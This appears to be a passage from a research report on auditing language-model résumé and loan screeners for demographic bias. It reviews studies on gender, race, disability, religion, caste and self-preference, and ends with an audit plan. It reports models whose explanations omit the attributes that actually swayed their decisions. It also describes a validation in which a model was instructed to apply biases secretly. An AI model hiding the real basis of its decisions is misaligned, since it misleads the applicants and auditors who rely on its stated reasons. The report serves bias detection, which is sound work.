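| Model | In favour of women | In favour of Black applicants | In favour of Spanish speakers |
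|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | – | 3.3 | – |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.0 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.9 | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.8 to 3.0 | 2.8 to 3.4 | – |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | – | 2.7 to 3.1 | – |
| QwQ-32B | 3.1 to 3.7 | 3.5 to 5.1 | 4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8 to 5.1 | 3.0 to 3.7 | – |

A dash usually means that the program dropped the attribute because the model cited it, so it does not show that the model was unbiased.

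The gender and race effects are in the same direction as those Karvonen and Marks found by hand. The Spanish effect was new. The job description included no language requirement, and a follow-up test suggested that QwQ-32B was responding partly to ethnicity or culture, not just to the ability to speak another language.

The researchers also tested decisions on loans and university admissions. Claude Sonnet 4's loan approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher when a sentence gave the applicant a minority religion. The test used 2,500 applications, and the published p-value implies that the two versions received different decisions in about 350 pairs, roughly 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against it. The model cited religion in only 12.4% of these pairs. In one, it rejected one version because of the applicant's debts but approved the other because good credit outweighed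 the same debts.

Arcuschin and colleagues call the effect sizes lower bounds because their strict test suppresses borderline findings. That is a good reason to expect more biases than they list, but not larger ones. A strict test tends to exaggerate the effects that pass it, because an estimate that happens to be too high is more likely to pass. Stopping early when the evidence looks strong also tends to exaggerate effects.

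To check the method, the researchers told Gemma 3 27B to favour or penalise particular attributes in loan decisions, either secretly or openly. The program found 34 of the 40 secret biases, got the direction of each one right, and correctly dropped all 40 open ones.

### What the search can miss

The search can find only the attributes that a model proposes after reading the source résumés. There are 1,336 hiring inputs, the same as the number of baseline résumés in the 2023 experiment by Veldanda and colleagues, from which Karvonen and Marks took their material, so the two sets are probably the same. If so, none of the résumés mentioned a pregnancy, parental leave or a political party, and the model would have been unlikely to propose these attributes. The search could then have missed the largest gaps in the 2023 results. The set would also contain only 334 different résumés, each under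 four names, which would provide weaker evidence than 1,336 independent inputs. Auditors can make up for missing attributes because the program lets them add their own.

The search also drops biases that a model mentions in its explanations. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related attribute in 67.5% of its explanations of the original inputs, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In admissions, it counted an applicant's background as an advantage because it "adds diversity value". An employer would want to know about such an effect whether or not the explanations mention it, so a hiring audit that uses this method should also measure the effects of the attributes the search drops.

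The language model that decides whether an explanation cites an attribute agreed with human judges on 84 of 100 examples. When it was wrong, it usually detected a citation where the judges saw none. These errors hide real biases more often than they create false ones.

A person still has to decide whether an effect is unfair. Both Gemma models approved loans more often for applicants who wrote formally, by 3.3 and 4.4 points. That could disadvantage people with less education, but some lenders might defend it.

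### Disability

Research on human employers can also suggest attributes to test, in addition to those a model proposes. Keita and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly all the field experiments published between 2005 and 2020. It found that employers discriminated against disabled, older and less attractive applicants at least as severely as against applicants from ethnic minorities. Audits of language models have examined these attributes far less than race and gender.

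Disability has the most evidence. Glazko and colleagues had GPT-4 compare a CV with longer versions that listed extra achievements related to different disabilities. They repeated each comparison ten times, then did the same with a custom version of GPT-4 they had instructed to avoid prejudice against disabled people. The table shows how often each model ranked the longer CV first.

| Disability mentioned | GPT-4 | Custom version |
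|---|---|---|
| Disability in general | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Blindness | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Depression | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Cerebral palsy | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Deafness | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Autism | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Total | 15 of 60 | 37 of 60 |

GPT-4 often gave the disability-related items as a reason for ranking the longer CV lower, for instance by describing the applicant's research as "narrow". The instructions greatly reduced the bias for deafness but not at all for depression, so an auditor who tested only "disability" would have overestimated the improvement. However, the experiment used only one CV and one job.

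Employers often ask about disability on a separate form. Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, created three candidates with the same name and qualifications. One said they had a disability, one said they did not, and one declined to answer. GPT-4o-mini and four small open models each chose one candidate for jobs in 16 occupations. All five models chose the candidate who reported no disability most often. GPT-4o-mini chose the candidate who declined to answer even less often than the one who reported a disability.

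This design avoids the problem of the missing neutral sentence because every candidate answers the same question. But a model that must choose one of three equal candidates can reveal a slight preference that would rarely lead it to reject anyone in ordinary screening. Wang, Shen and Thaler's test of finished models used candidates with different qualifications and still found a disability penalty of about 8%. Together, these results make disability the best-supported case of bias against a disadvantaged group in models that tend to favour women and Black applicants.

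*ABLEIST* (Phutane, Jung and colleagues, 2025) studied what models write about disabled applicants. Six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7, wrote 2,820 conversations between two hiring managers about applicants for teaching or software engineering jobs. Of the conversations about disabled applicants, 99.7% contained at least one of eight harmful patterns, such as doubting the applicant's independence or valuing them as a symbol of diversity. In one, a manager worried that parents "might be unsure about a blind teacher". Standard moderation tools flagged none of the conversations.

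The headline figure, up to 58 times as much harm as for applicants with no stated identity, is less informative. Five of the eight patterns concern disability directly, so they could hardly appear in a conversation that did not mention the applicant's disability status. The prompts also made the applicant's identity central to the discussion. The results are a warning about written assessments, but they do not measure how often models reject disabled applicants.

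### Religion, caste and sexual orientation

Evidence on religion in hiring is still limited. *MIRAGE* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) presents a test in which a model scores a CV from 1 to 5, and only one phrase identifies the applicant as Muslim, Christian, Jewish, Hindu or secular. The evidence in each case is deliberately borderline. However, the paper describes its numerical results as placeholders, so it has no findings yet.

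Its main measure also ignores direction, because it averages the absolute difference between the scores of the Muslim and non-Muslim versions. A model that added or subtracted a point at random would appear biased even if it treated both groups equally on average. The researchers plan to report signed differences as well, and an auditor should rely mainly on those.

Results on caste are mixed. *Invisible Filters* (2025) tested whether names that signal caste or region changed four models' scores for Indian interview transcripts. It found no significant effect, but with only 400 data points it could have missed a modest gap. *Can AI Judge You?* found no significant association in a larger test of surnames, but it cites work by Zaveri and Shah in which models shortlisted names from dominant castes more often. All three tests signalled caste by name, so a null result may mean that a model ignores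 caste or that it does not associate a particular surname with one. Phutane and colleagues instead stated whether an applicant was Brahmin or Dalit (a group that has long faced severe discrimination). They found that tokenism and praise for being inspirational were more common when a disabled applicant also belonged to a marginalised caste or gender.

There appears to be no comparable hiring audit of sexual orientation. The nearest evidence concerns gender identity. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) gave 120 résumés gender-neutral names followed by "she/her", "he/him" or "they/them". The models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 2, generally rated the "they/them" applicants as the most qualified, but did not consistently hire them more or less often than men. These models are old, and the researchers note that the models may not have understood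 the pronouns.

### Text written by the screening model

A screening model may also prefer résumés that it wrote itself. No law protects applicants who write their own résumés, so an audit based on legal categories would not test for this preference.

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, collected 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI became common. They had seven models write new versions, then tested which versions each model preferred when screening. After adjusting for text quality, they found that most larger models showed a bias of 67% to 82% towards their own versions over the human ones. These figures seem to be differences in selection rates, not shares of wins, because the researchers count DeepSeek-V3's 28% against GPT-4o as a preference for its own versions, whereas a 28% share of wins would mean that it preferred GPT-4o's.

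Models were less consistent in preferring their own text to other models' text. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own versions over those of Llama 3.3 70B by 69%, but GPT-4o and Llama showed no consistent preference. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified applicants with human-written résumés. The advantage was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting.

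These effects are much larger than most recent race and gender gaps. The result depends on how well the researchers adjusted for quality, because a model may improve a résumé in ways that a quality score misses, which would make part of the preference reasonable. Telling the screener to ignore who wrote a résumé, or combining its vote with those of smaller models, reduced the preference by 17% to 63%. The bias could also put some demographic groups at a disadvantage if they use AI to write their résumés less often than others.

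### No new test of pregnancy, parental leave and party

No one appears to have published a repeat of the 2023 tests for bias on pregnancy, parental leave and political party using models from 2025 or 2026. Employers therefore cannot use the original results to determine how today's models treat these applicants. The gaps may have disappeared or remained. Between Claude and Claude-2, most of the political party gap disappeared, but much of the pregnancy gap remained.

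The closest recent work on political bias concerns models' opinions. Arcuschin and colleagues adapted an earlier test in which a model answers questions as a Democrat or a Republican would. The model's rate of agreement changed 1.6 to 3 times as much when it answered as a Republican as when it answered as a Democrat. This suggests the model's usual answers are closer to a Democrat's, but the test does not measure how the model treats applicants from either party.

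### Stated attitudes and decisions

Asking models for their views on employment gaps or older workers is much easier than testing their decisions about applicants. *BiasLab* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models for such views in 12 languages and collected 43,200 responses on six workplace topics. Each topic had two opposing statements. On employment gaps, one statement was that a candidate with a gap "performs as well on the job" as one without, and the other was that the candidate does not. Models could agree or disagree, strongly or not, and the researchers converted the answers to a scale from −2 to +2.

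All ten models leaned towards the view that candidates with gaps perform equally well, with average scores ranging from +0.34 for DeepSeek V3.2 to +1.78 for GPT-5.2. None of the models judged a résumé in this study, so these scores do not show whether they would penalise a parent who returns from leave. A model can agree with a general statement about performance and still reject a particular résumé because its most recent experience is two years old.

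Guey and colleagues report that nine of the ten models leaned towards older workers in their attitudes. In the hiring decisions tested by Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, however, all ten finished models called back older applicants 1.2 to 12.7 points less often. The two experiments used different sets of models, so they do not show that any one model's attitudes and decisions conflict. Even so, an auditor cannot assume that a favourable attitude will lead to favourable decisions.

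The lean towards older workers is also weaker than it sounds. To combine the two statements, the researchers reversed the sign of the second before averaging. Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.92 on the claim that organisations benefit more from hiring younger workers. The published +0.43 for the opposite claim has its sign reversed, so the original score was −0.43. The model therefore rejected both claims and only rejected the first more strongly:

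(−0.92 + 0.43) / 2 ≈ −0.25

The same is true of most of the other models. They seem to rate neither age group as better, which makes the penalty in their actual decisions more striking.

### A test plan

An auditor can combine these methods into one test. It should cover the attributes that the law protects where the employer hires, and others that have produced gaps in people's or models' judgments. For an American employer, that means at least race, gender, age, disability, pregnancy, parental leave, religion, sexual orientation, political party and the source of the text. An employer in India would add caste.

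To make the signals about equally strong, the auditor can put each one in the same kind of résumé entry. The following examples change one detail at a time:

| Attribute | Versions to compare | Neutral control |
|---|---|---|
| Race | Treasurer of a Black engineers' association | Treasurer of a regional engineers' association |
| Religion | Treasurer of a Muslim, Christian, Jewish or Hindu student society | Treasurer of a student film society |
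| Party | Treasurer of a county Democratic or Republican committee | Treasurer of a county history society |
| Sexual orientation | Treasurer of an LGBTQ staff network | Treasurer of a staff sports network |
| Disability | Treasurer of a deaf, autistic or blind students' association | Treasurer of a first-year students' association |
| Parental leave | Two years away to raise children, as a mother or a father | Two years away to travel |
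| Pregnancy | Away from March to June on maternity leave | Away from March to June to finish a course |
| Source of text | Same facts, written by the screening model or another model | Same facts, written by a person |

An auditor can signal an applicant's gender with names and pronouns. Age is harder to vary on its own, because an older applicant with the same work history seems to have progressed more slowly. The auditor could give the older applicant an earlier career in an unrelated field and the younger one a matching period of unrelated study.

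Signals with similar wording can differ in strength, so the auditor should ask the model separately to identify each applicant's group. Keita and colleagues ran such a check on 504 résumé versions. Four models identified Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic applicants as intended in at least 98.5% of answers, but Native American applicants in only 48% and White applicants in 8%. In most of the failures, the models answered "cannot tell". A small gap for Native American applicants in that experiment could therefore mean that the models often missed the signal. The auditor should then repeat the test with weaker signals, such as the languages and hobbies that Tan and colleagues used.

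The 2023 tests of pregnancy and leave lacked this neutral control. *HALF* (2025), a set of fairness tests that includes 500 pairs of jobs and candidates, shows why an unchanged résumé cannot replace it. It compares a résumé without demographic details with six versions that begin with phrases such as "Arab female software engineer". If a model treats the six versions differently from one another, the stated identity explains the difference, but if it treats them differently from the plain résumé, the unusual opening could also be the cause. An auditor should use several neutral details for each attribute, since any single one may have its own associations.

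The audit should cover every type of answer that the employer uses. Across the models that Gerszberg and colleagues tested, women were 14% more likely to be hired than men with the same résumé, but most models offered them less pay. An audit that only asked whether to hire each applicant would have missed the pay gap. Asking the models for reasons lowered hiring rates by 15% to 40% in the same experiment, which can change how many applicants are close enough to the cutoff for a bias to affect the decision. The audit should therefore ask for reasons if the employer's software does.

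The résumés should include good fits for the job, poor fits and borderline cases, with labels that the auditor has checked. The auditor should report the gaps in true positive rate, selection rate and false positive rate, all with their signs. True positive rate gaps alone missed most of GPT-3.5's response to the pregnancy flag in 2023.

With 1,000 fitting résumés and 10% discordant pairs, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a TPR gap of about 2.8 points. With a Bonferroni correction for 16 comparisons, the smallest gap it can detect at that rate rises to about 3.8 points. If the auditor adds 1,000 non-fitting résumés and makes 25 versions of all 2,000 résumés, a yes-or-no test takes 50,000 prompts. That is practical, since Gerszberg and colleagues needed about 180,000 for most of their models.

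Testing every combination of attributes would take far more résumés, so the auditor has to choose a few combinations that raise a specific concern. Race and gender should be tested together because GPT-3.5 penalised Black men but not Black women. Age and gender should be too, since Guey and colleagues cite a study in which ChatGPT rated older men as more qualified but presented women as younger and less experienced. Testing pregnancy and race together would show whether the penalty for one depends on the other. Each of these tests compares two gaps, so it needs about twice as many résumés as measuring a single gap with the same precision.

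The auditor should also set aside some résumés for a search like that of Arcuschin and colleagues. A language model could read a sample of the employer's real applications and propose attributes missing from the list, and the auditor could test them on résumés the model has not read. Applicants to a hospital and a building firm reveal different things about themselves, so the search may add different attributes for each employer.
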